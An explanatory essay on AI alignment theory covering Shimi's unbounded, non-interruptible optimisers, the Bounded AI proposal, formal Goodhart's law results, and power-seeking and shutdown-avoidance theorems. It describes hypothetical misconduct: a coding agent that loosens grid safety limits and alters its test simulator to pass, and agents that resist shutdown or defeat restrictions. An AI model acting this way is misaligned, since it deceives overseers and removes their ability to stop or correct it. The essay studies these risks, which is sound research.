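# Unbounded, non-interruptible optimisers and the case for building bounded AI systems instead

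## What are unbounded, non-interruptible optimisers and bounded systems?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Researchers who fear that a failure of alignment could be catastrophic have told very different stories about how it would happen. In some, one program improves itself so fast that nobody can react. In others, no single system takes over, but the world comes to depend on AI systems that it could switch off only by a global agreement it cannot reach. In *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture on 29 July 2022, Adam Shimi proposed that these stories share a core: something pushes the world towards a goal with a strength that nobody can put a limit on, and nobody can stop it part-way. He called this "unbounded atomic optimization".

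Three years later, in *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), Mateusz Bagiński and Justin Shovelain of Convergence Analysis, an organisation that works on AI strategy, drew a practical proposal from his description. If those two properties together create the danger, developers could build systems that lack them. Bagiński and Shovelain called such systems Bounded AI.

### Optimisation, and why two properties matter

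In computer science, optimisation usually means a search inside a program, for instance for the number that makes some function as small as possible. Shimi uses the word for a physical process, adapting a definition from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization*. Flint describes systems that move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end points, and keep doing so when disturbed. A team building a house is part of such a system, because if a vandal knocks down some walls overnight, the builders put them back the next day. So is a program computing the square root of two, which still converges on 1.414 if a programmer overwrites its running estimate. Billiard balls in motion don't behave this way, since a small nudge leaves them at rest somewhere quite different.

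The tendency comes in degrees. Flint considers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley a weak case, because a barrier on the slope would stop it. A system that also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can cope with the barrier and many other disturbances.

In short, Shimi defines optimisation as pushing the world towards a given set of states. A search inside a computer matters to him only as a means of finding better ways to act. He also refers to the amount of optimisation, which is roughly the effort that goes into the push. It grows when the target is smaller or further from the present state of the world, when the system must reach it with high probability, and when the world must then stay there. He concedes that this quantity is "underdefined". Any proposal to limit it therefore has the same weakness, because engineers cannot easily verify a limit on something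 they have no agreed way to measure.

An unbounded optimiser has finite power, but with no known upper limit. Everything that has optimised the world so far has had fairly clear limits. As Shimi observes, no emperor has escaped death or kept his will in force for thousands of years. People also manipulate each other with only moderate success. If a machine could put arbitrarily more effort into persuasion, nobody could say which beliefs would survive it. This is a safety problem because engineers design protections for an expected range of force, and here they do not know the range. On this definition, boundedness depends partly on human knowledge, so two identical machines could be classified differently if only one machine's builders had good grounds for believing that its effects had a ceiling.

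The second property is that people cannot halt the process before it finishes. Shimi calls such a process "atomic", a term from distributed computing, where no other process can observe an atomic operation half-done. A reader of Conjecture's essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, complained that the word only made people ask what it meant and suggested "non-interruptible", the term Bagiński and Shovelain also chose. An optimiser can be non-interruptible even if halting it is physically possible, because doing so may take enormous resources or require solving a problem such as worldwide coordination. It can also be non-interruptible because it is very fast, or because people cannot follow what it is doing or agree to stop it.

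Shimi arrived at the second property, non-interruptibility, through discussions with Flint, who was asking how aligning AI differs from aligning other things. People try to steer societies with laws and property rights, companies with policies and incentives, animals with selective breeding, and themselves with habits. Shimi grants that all of these systems optimise, and that in principle each could do so without much limit, but they do it slowly enough for people to watch the results and change course. Cathedral builders, for example, saw cracks open over decades and had time to repair them.

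Shimi does not spell out the reverse case, in which a system is bounded but cannot be interrupted. Nobody can stop a demolition charge once it goes off, but engineers know in advance how far the blast will reach and can clear the area. An unbounded, non-interruptible optimiser has no known limit that people could prepare for, and they could not stop it to correct a mistake, so they would have to get its goal right at the first attempt.

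That last condition matters because power does no harm if it serves the right end. Shimi says that the two properties are not enough for catastrophe, and that most scenarios also require a flawed goal. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they give the system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximates what they want. Shimi's example is a ten-digit bank balance as a proxy for "make me rich". A common way to train a system on such a goal is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system's parameters to make behaviour that earned a higher numerical reward more likely. The systems that cause most concern are agents, AI systems that choose and carry out sequences of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. But an optimiser in Flint's or Shimi's sense need not be an agent. In one of Shimi's scenarios, the economy as a whole does the optimising.

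Shimi argues that a frame covering many scenarios must be at least as probable as each one of them, so disbelief in one scenario is a poor reason to dismiss the risk. This is valid, but it sets only a minimum probability. Someone who thinks each scenario is very unlikely may still think the same of the whole class, and Shimi accepts that the real task is to estimate how likely unbounded, non-interruptible optimisation is in any form. He also admits that the frame depends on the problem being hard. If each generation of AI is only a little stronger than the last, people may have time to adapt between generations, which would make the process interruptible. Shimi suspects that this is wishful thinking, but his evidence is mostly the general drift towards faster and less comprehensible automation, which weakens the objection without refuting it.

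### Bounded AI and the Goldilocks zone

Bagiński and Shovelain start by asking what options remain if the world will not pause AI development or slow it much, and if researchers will not find out in time how to make arbitrarily strong AI good for humanity. They stress in a footnote that they do not claim either supposition is true. They are looking for strategies that would reduce the risk in the unlucky worlds where both hold. A reader who expects a pause, or who expects alignment to go well, could accept most of their reasoning and still see little need for the proposal.

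By their definition, which they describe as loose, a Bounded AI can have effects large enough to realise the benefits of superintelligence, but only within a chosen domain of application. Its effects within that domain are constrained further, so that it does no great damage there either. They use "superintelligence" broadly, to include machines that outdo anything humans could ever manage, whether through better thinking, speed, sheer numbers or access to information.

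Unbounded AI, by contrast, is any system for which people cannot justify an upper bound on its capabilities that would exclude catastrophe. A powerful system that happens to be harmless still counts as unbounded if nobody can show why it must be harmless, so the burden of proof is on the developer. Some systems are neither bounded nor unbounded, such as a pocket calculator, which is safely confined but has no large effects. The authors' best existing example of a bounded system is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. In their view, it could remove bottlenecks in biological research and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

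The paper describes a space with one dimension for each skill an AI system might have. A system's capability profile, meaning how able it is at each skill, determines its position in the space. Two thresholds run through the space. Combinations of skills beyond the higher one make a system an unbounded, non-interruptible optimiser. Those beyond the lower one can deliver a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence. The paper calls the region between the two thresholds the Goldilocks zone.

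The thresholds concern combinations of capabilities, so a single intelligence score cannot show which side of them a system is on. The authors give the example of a laboratory assistant that searches for promising drugs and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs. It needs to understand the literature, set up searches among chemical compounds and design experiments. It should not be good at modelling human psychology, or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself to other machines. If it also had those two skills, it might cross the upper threshold. Systems in the zone will therefore have "spiked" profiles, strong in some skills and deliberately lacking others, and each will be useful in only a few domains.

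The authors conjecture that the zone offers a safe way to get most of what people want from superintelligence. Their open questions include whether the zone exists, how large it is, and how stable a system's position inside it would be. A system might leave the zone because it learns, because somebody modifies it, or because its surroundings change in a way that makes the old limits irrelevant.

### Specifying a bounded system

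The capability space shows where to aim but not what to check, so Bagiński and Shovelain propose a specification with four entries. These describe how bounded and how interruptible the system's effects are, both inside and outside the domain, and need not be numbers. Bagiński and Shovelain do not fill in the grid for the laboratory assistant, but the limits and safety measures they list for it fit roughly as follows.

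| | Bounds on effects | Interruptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | Tests only in glassware or on organoids; a search biased towards drugs similar to ones already tested | A trustworthy human or a non-AI system must assess each experiment before it runs |
| Outside the domain | No skill at persuasion or at copying itself to other computers | Long animal and human trials, which doctors can stop, stand between a candidate drug and the public |

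The specification describes the whole deployed system, which may include several models, the software that lets them act, filters on their output and human supervision. It covers all of this because software for taking actions lets a model do more, and monitoring can limit what it does. A system counts as Bounded AI if the four entries in its specification are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage.

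The authors want tighter bounds outside the domain than inside it, since people usually have less control over the wider world than over a laboratory or an operating theatre. Effects should have no way to spread between the domain and the world outside it. The developer must also understand the domain well enough to fill in the grid honestly, which excludes some tempting uses. The authors think automating AI alignment research as a whole fails this test, because the possible harm is large and the field is poorly understood. Parts of that research might pass, where people can reliably check the results.

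Boundedness and interruptibility can partly substitute for each other. Someone who is certain that a system cannot do serious harm has little need to be able to stop it. The less certain they are, the more safety depends on being able to stop the system in time. The chance of disaster is the chance that the bound fails multiplied by the chance that nobody then stops the system. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. If the bound has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, attempts to stop the system can also fail once in a thousand times. If the bound has a one-in-ten chance of failing, those attempts can fail only once in 100,000 times.

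The second number in the multiplication has to describe how well people can stop a system that has already turned out stronger than they believed. Such a system is probably harder to stop than the one on which they tested the off switch. The authors note that a bounded system is easier to interrupt, so a good bound strengthens both protections. By the same reasoning, a bad bound weakens both. The authors also state that the second protection assumes that harmful effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and that people who notice them can still prevent the worst. They place the systems that rely on this near the top of the Goldilocks zone and compare running them to playing with fire with enough extinguishers at hand.

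The case for bounded AI therefore rests on three claims. The first is that powerful optimisers with imperfect goals would tend towards catastrophe and would be hard to stop. If this is false, the restrictions have drawbacks but no benefit. The second is that bounded systems are feasible, meaning that the Goldilocks zone exists and engineers can keep a system inside it. The third is that developers would adopt bounded systems instead of unbounded ones, although Bagiński and Shovelain themselves wrote in 2025 that the largest AI companies had no interest in systems that are safe because they are bounded.

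## Why might optimising an imperfect goal end in catastrophe?

The case for bounded AI depends on the claim that hard optimisation of a flawed goal tends to end in disaster, rather than just a poor result. In his essay for Conjecture, Shimi described two ways this could happen, one for goals with a fixed target and one for goals that are never finished. Other researchers have since tried to prove parts of the claim, and their theorems make its assumptions clearer.

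### Fixed targets and open-ended goals

Suppose someone tells a very powerful system to produce 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, which Shimi puts at about twice current production. This target can be met without turning the planet into paperclips, but it is loose, meaning that a vast number of possible worlds satisfy it, including many that nobody would want. Shimi also assumes that the system must reach the target with high probability and then stay there.

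Once enough factories are running to meet the target, more effort can only make success more certain and more lasting. Strikes, wars and changes in the law all threaten production, and people cause all three. A system with enough power could therefore improve its odds by rebuilding the Earth around paperclip production, without humans to interfere. Very different targets would favour the same precautions, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

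The goal limits the number of paperclips but not how certain the system tries to be of making them. A system that keeps working to raise its chance of success is maximising that chance, and it can always find something more to do. Shimi lists several ways the argument could fail. Designers might write a better proxy, such as one that a 95% chance of success for a single year would fully satisfy. Realistic goals may not require so much certainty. The incentive to take over the planet may also be weaker than it looks, because a system of ordinary ability that tried would probably fail and end up with no paperclips. The argument therefore applies only to systems strong enough to expect success.

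Other goals can never be completed. A utility function gives every state of the world a score, and the system looks for the state with the highest one. Shimi's best guess is that this leads to catastrophe under two conditions. The first is that the states people had in mind when they chose the function have scores far below the maximum. Someone who asks for as much money as possible is probably picturing a large house, but the largest possible bank balance would require turning the universe into computer memory to store the number. The second is that every state of the world scoring above some physically achievable level is terrible.

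If both conditions hold, disaster follows almost by definition once the system is strong enough to reach the threshold score. Shimi's argument gives no reason to fear a weaker system. The hard part is showing that real objectives meet the condition about terrible states, since a single good state above the threshold would break it, and Shimi leaves this open.

### When does a proxy stop working?

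Goodhart's law is a more general claim about what the highest scores contain: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when someone optimises it hard. To put this in mathematical form, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

M = G + ξ

where M is a candidate's score on the proxy, G is how good the candidate really is, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. A candidate could be a research paper, a strategic plan or a trained AI model. Optimising harder means keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates with the highest scores, say the top 1% instead of the top 10%. The question is what happens to G among the candidates that remain.

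*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes three regimes. In the benign regime, harder selection keeps producing better candidates. In the weak regime, the correlation between score and goal falls to zero among the top candidates, so further selection achieves nothing. In the strong regime, the correlation turns negative and further selection makes the true result worse.

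Which regime applies depends largely on how quickly extreme values become rare in the tails of two distributions, that of true value and that of error. Height has a light tail, since no adult is three times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are a million times richer than others. A candidate with an extremely high score either is extremely good or has an extremely large error in its favour. If huge errors are much more common than huge true values, the top-scoring candidates will mostly be those with huge errors.

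Suppose the goal and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal's variance is four times the error's. About 80% of an extreme score then reflects real quality, however extreme the score is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an error that follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. They found that as selection tightens, the average true value first rises and then falls sharply. They estimate that with errors of this kind, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can backfire even when the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99.

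But the average true value falls only to 0.5, where it was before any selection. When the error is independent of the goal, choosing candidates for their errors amounts to choosing them at random. The optimisation is then wasted effort, but it is catastrophic only if a random candidate would be. For this reason, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "strong" and "weak" differently. It keeps "strong" for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum, and counts a case like this one as weak.

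To get unlimited harm, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to let the error depend on the goal, so that the largest errors are most common among the worst candidates. Company accounts may be like this, since reported profits can be furthest from the truth at firms that commit fraud. An investor who picks only the firms with the highest reported profits will then end up with the frauds. In such cases, the weight of the error's tail is a poor measure of the danger. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example with a heavy-tailed error in which the average true value of the selected candidates falls towards zero, its minimum, as the score they must exceed rises. It falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the required score cuts the average to a quarter with one setting of the tail, and can cut it to a sixteenth with a lighter one.

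Feedback between a system and its surroundings can link the goal and the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes users' tastes. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm, and the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the best measured score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version available scored 56,539. They don't consider this toy example compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that a fairly high correlation guarantees very little about how well the version with the best measured score meets the true goal.

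Maier and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI the strong regime is a "plausible default". They reason that error comes from two sources. The proxy is incomplete, and training never produces a model that fully satisfies even the proxy, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are finite. The error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so its tail is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's. Since nobody can express the true goal mathematically, nobody can work out in advance where further optimisation will begin to do harm.

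This last point is a good reason for caution, but not knowing the shape of the error's tail isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. The argument that many unconstrained directions lead to a heavy tail is informal, and there is some evidence against it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and then train an AI system to score well on it. They measured the tails of such reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They also prove that when the error is light-tailed, stronger optimisation can achieve arbitrarily high utility.

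They also warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the real world. Some policies would then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model was before this training. Their title refers to this outcome, although a system that is no better than its starting point is much less serious than a global catastrophe.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

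The work on tails does not establish how bad the highest-scoring outcomes would be in a world that a very capable agent can reshape. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) approach this question by asking how much information about human preferences a goal must contain to be safe.

In this model, a designer has a true reward, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome is a complete record of the future. For a coding agent, it would include all the prompts, data and test logs that the agent will ever see. The designer can give the agent only a proxy reward, and sets it without knowing which outcomes the environment makes possible. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

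The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is a robot with an uninformed policy, such as the random movements that an untrained neural network produces. It will fall over and lie there, useless, but the world stays about as good as it was. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises an uninformed reward, which is much more dangerous. If an untrained network scores its camera images, the robot will do all it can to produce high-scoring images, whatever they show, and the world may end up looking nothing like the present one. Such a world would probably have a true reward close to zero. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between the true rewards in these two cases.

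This definition of catastrophe is broader than the everyday one. If the threshold is set close to the value of the uninformed policy, even a slightly worse world counts as a catastrophe. In the paper's more serious example, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs an energy grid, and rewards the agent for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a limit. The agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Anyone who foresaw this trick could rule it out, but the paper expresses doubt that anyone could list all such tricks in advance.

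Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(threshold, baseline)

Attainability concerns single outcomes. It is the best chance that a fully informed agent would have of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The baseline is the expected true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far apart two probabilities are:

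D(x, y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

A toy lottery illustrates the formula. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and worth 1, and the rest are unsafe and worth 0. Each outcome also carries a random label between one and a million. After the designer has written the proxy, one label is drawn, and only outcomes with that label can happen. The agent brings about whichever of these the proxy ranks highest. Since the designer doesn't know which label will be drawn, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest for many different labels, and ranking outcomes correctly for one label doesn't help with another.

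If the safety threshold is 0.5, the proxy must get this right for half the labels on average. Each label then requires D(0.5, 0.01) = 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.505, or about 2.33 bits. A million labels require about 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Conveying this information through choices between pairs of answers would be harder, because each choice carries at most one bit, but a large company could plausibly collect a few million choices.

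So a one-in-a-million attainability doesn't make a safe goal prohibitively expensive to specify. With the same threshold and baseline, the minimum grows as follows.

| Attainability | Minimum information | Size as a file |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 291 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 291 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 291 gigabytes |
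| One in a quintillion | 2.3 quintillion bits | 291,000 terabytes |

Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive on the basis of a different multiplication. They suppose that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover perhaps "millions or billions" of outcomes. Their conclusion depends mostly on the terabyte figure, which is questionable. D depends on how much information it takes to single out some safe outcome, which can be far less than it takes to write one out in full. If one outcome in 100 is safe, seven bits are enough. For D to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be smaller than one divided by a number with almost five trillion digits. That is conceivable if the outcomes include every possible string of data, since nearly all of these are noise. Otherwise, the requirement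 is prohibitive only if attainability is far below one in a billion.

We can expect attainability to be that low because an outcome is a complete record, which includes events the agent doesn't control, such as which customer logs in first. If a record contains 40 events that are each as unpredictable as a coin toss, no agent can bring about one particular record with a probability above about one in a trillion, or one in a quintillion if there are 60. A real record would contain many more such events.

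### Do the assumptions hold?

Most differences between such records don't matter to anyone. This is a problem for the theorem, which assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, a designer who says that one outcome is good has said nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single line in a log.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version of the theorem that allows some generalisation. They group outcomes into clusters, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward and different clusters have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that this is unlikely to help much. If similar outcomes are possible in exactly the same environments, and each environment is deterministic, a cluster is no easier to reach than any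 one of its members.

The coin tosses show how this reply can fail. We can group all the records that differ only in irrelevant tosses into one cluster. Each record is possible only if the tosses fall in one particular way, but some record in the cluster is possible however they fall. The cluster's attainability can therefore be close to one, even if each record's attainability is one in a trillion. Grouping the records this way reduces the minimum information from 291 gigabytes to about two bits.

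The requirement stays astronomical only if every cluster is extremely hard to reach, including any cluster of futures that closely resemble the present. A defender could answer that real clusters are tiny because small differences matter a lot. For example, two grids may produce identical test results even though somebody has tampered with the simulator of one of them. The main dispute is therefore how far human preferences generalise across outcomes, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of this to later work.

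The theorem also requires the designer to fix the proxy in advance, which is why the lottery takes so many bits. A designer who could wait for the draw would need to deal with only one label, which would take 2.33 bits. The authors agree that updating the proxy during use should help. A designer could give feedback while watching the agent, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what people want. They hope future work will establish when this averts catastrophe. Updating will help only if people can correct the agent before it does serious damage. If they can't interrupt it, its objective is fixed in practice, so the theorem fits Shimi's non-interruptible optimisers better than it fits systems under continuous supervision.

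Real systems don't maximise perfectly. The paper proves that weaker optimisation of an imperfect proxy can do better than an uninformed policy. It also notes that companies often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early, and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system isn't explicitly optimising anything when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. The paper leaves open when frozen systems are safe. Its abstract states that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. That may be right, but a trained system may not pursue its training objective. Maier and colleagues argue that it never does so exactly. They count this as a further source of error, but it also means that a theorem about perfect maximisers describes no actual system.

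Finally, the model covers only consequentialist objectives, which judge outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Developers can also reward actions directly, for example by training a system to imitate what people do. Marklund and colleagues reply that superintelligence is promising because it could do things that humans don't know how to do. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing the cure, but nobody can demonstrate the steps for the agent to copy. This is a good reason to expect developers to keep using outcome-based rewards, but they could still combine the two approaches, for example by rewarding a cure while allowing only experiments that a person has approved.

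### Catastrophic proxies exist, but how common are they?

Marklund and colleagues treat the true reward as random, and much of their result depends on how they assume it varies. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, avoid that assumption by asking only what is possible. They imagine researchers who check that an agent's values closely match human ones before deploying it, and ask whether the agent could pass this check and still drive the world to the state that people like least.

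One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. Suppose the test tolerates disagreement about one setting in four. An agent that agrees with people about the three harmless settings but values the crash at 1 will then pass, and given enough power, it will cause the crash.

When people regard no state as perfect, any test that tolerates even one disagreement will let some catastrophic agent through. If people regard many states as perfect, a test can tolerate more disagreements and still exclude such agents. For example, if 10 states out of 100 are perfect, a catastrophic agent must disagree with people about at least 11 of the 100, so a test that allows ten disagreements excludes it.

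If the world varies continuously and the test samples states from a continuous distribution, no tolerance is strict enough to rule out catastrophe. This can be proved by taking human values and adding a very thin spike at the worst state. Random checks will almost never land on the spike, but an optimiser with unlimited power will eventually find it.

Even an agent that cares about everything people care about can go wrong if it weighs those things differently. One paper describes a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. If it gives enough weight to quantity, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

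Cross and colleagues say they have shown that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that they are likely. They call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies will be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often training produces each possible set of values, and they have no result on that. Their definition also concerns what happens as optimising power grows without bound. An agent with limited power might never concentrate on a thin spike, so the result is a better argument for restraining optimisers than for expecting disaster from every optimiser with an imperfect goal.

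### From lost value to extinction

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) deals directly with human extinction, which these theorems do not. It formulates an "extinction-level Goodhart's law", by which almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. In the weak version, extinction follows only in the limit of extreme optimisation, with no estimate of how much optimisation is enough. The paper takes no position on whether the law is true. Experiments are a poor way to find out, since a test that confirmed the law would be a disaster, so the paper examines what a theoretical model would have to contain to investigate it.

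A representative argument for the law starts from the premise that people can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics. An agent with a misspecified goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources. Humans need their bodies and their environment to survive, so enough disruption would kill them. Restrictions on the agent will fail if it is powerful enough, because it could manipulate people, build other machines to act for it, dismantle the safeguards, or do something nobody foresaw.

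A model that can test this argument must represent each of its steps. "Human" and "harm" can't be basic elements of the model, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. The agent must be able to take apart nearly anything, and human extinction must be a possible result. The agent must also have at least one way to get around restrictions, such as manipulating other agents or destroying physical safeguards. For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to work out the agent's near-optimal strategy. Each of the other requirements makes that harder, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that meets them all may be beyond current methods.

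The abstract models of Marklund and colleagues and of Cross and colleagues fall short of this standard. Their outcomes have preassigned values, and the models don't represent the bodies and resources that an agent might take apart. They can support conclusions about lost value, but getting from lost value to extinction still requires informal argument.

The claim that restrictions fail matters most for bounded AI. Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, and Bagiński and Shovelain propose not building such an agent. The argument therefore applies to a bounded system only if the system can become more powerful than its designers expected or can defeat its restrictions with the abilities it already has.

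## Why might an optimiser resist being stopped, and can that be prevented?

If people can halt an AI system when its goal turns out to be flawed, they can limit the damage. But the system might be too fast, too opaque or too widely used for people to stop, even if it does nothing to protect itself. It might also resist being stopped because it has a reason to keep running. Better alarms and faster decisions would help with a system that doesn't resist, but one that does could also interfere with the alarms.

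### When nothing resists

Shimi's essay for Conjecture gives three reasons people may be unable to interrupt an optimiser, none of which requires the optimiser to defend itself.

The first is speed. Computers already carry out instructions far faster than people do, and Shimi sees no good reason to expect the gap to stop growing. Human supervision then becomes the slowest part of any automated process, and a company whose system seems to work well will be tempted to remove the supervision.

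People may also fail to stop a system because they don't understand what it is doing. Developers would like to understand their systems, since they could then give customers guarantees and improve their products faster. But even partly understanding a machine learning system takes a lot of time and energy, and developers can get impressive results without doing so. Competition therefore favours companies that put capability before understanding, and their staff may not realise that they should use the off switch, even if it works.

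The last reason is that people may fail to coordinate. If stopping the process requires a whole economy to give up some type of model, each user gains by carrying on while the others stop. Shimi thinks such a free rider could expect to collect all the benefits, provided it survives.

These obstacles vary in degree, and some have remedies. Stock exchanges deal with speed by automatically halting trading when prices fall too far. That works because an exchange knows which number to watch. If nobody understands an AI system well enough to identify a warning sign, an automatic halt has no trigger. Shimi's argument is about incentives, so it shows the direction of the pressure on developers but not its strength. A developer can still choose slower, supervised operation despite that pressure.

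### Why a system might have a reason to resist

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged unless their designers took care to prevent it. This was an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Nick Bostrom put into its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals, because these would raise their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. In an often-repeated example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an agent given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might rationally turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

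Sceptics replied that such stories project human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues studied whether the tendency could arise without any human-like drive in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), using agents in Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and each state gives it a reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

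They define the power of a state as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

power = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V − R)

Here V is the most reward the agent can collect starting from the state, and R is the reward for the state itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The average covers many possible reward functions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

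Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent stays in a single state forever, and its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. In a room with two states, where it can stay in whichever has the higher reward, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

The theorems don't depend on rewards being random in this way, because they consider every way of assigning any given set of rewards to the states. For example, suppose an agent must end up permanently in shutdown, the kitchen or the garage, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. Of the six ways to assign them, two give shutdown the highest reward and four give it to one of the rooms. With a thousand final states, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a thousand.

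Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Most reward functions, in this counting sense, lead such agents to avoid any state they can never leave, and researchers often model shutdown as such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's scoring.

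The proofs cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but real systems observe only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally. The count weights every assignment of rewards equally, though they concede in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some than others. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

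### How much do the theorems show?

Philosophers have questioned the step from these results to human disempowerment. Even if power is useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it, or may not pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the case for catastrophe requires showing that an agent would pursue power to that extent. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

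He adds that the theorems mostly concern shutdown avoidance, which explains why people might fail to switch off a system that is already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. This is a fair criticism of the theorems as a proof of catastrophe, but it matters less for interruptibility, where the question is whether an agent whose goal is already flawed would let people stop it.

Two of his other objections apply directly to shutdown. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might, for example, count different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland contains 998 final states and there are two outside it, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 998 of every 1,000 reward assignments. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to pacify them. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise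 these states as much the same and value them alike, the number of states is little help in predicting its behaviour, including whether it avoids shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, further develops the remaining objection, that an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. He imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. But this is no reason to expect a crime from someone with an ordinary upbringing. Similarly, the count matters for AI only if training could easily have produced the rearranged values.

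*Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, considers only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. It shows, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers the objection, because it accounts for training ruling out some goals. But the likelihood still depends on how many of the remaining goals favour each choice, and real training may make some of those goals more likely than others.

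Thorstad thinks an optimiser will prefer benign ways of pursuing its goal, because language models already understand a lot about morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can recognise a bad reading of its instructions, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do after long training to complete tasks. For that reason, researchers also test how models behave when shutdown threatens their work. Thorstad cites Simon Goldstein's research on the moral understanding of language models, but Goldstein does not think this understanding removes the problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still give instrumental convergence as a reason to expect AI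 systems to seek power and self-preservation.

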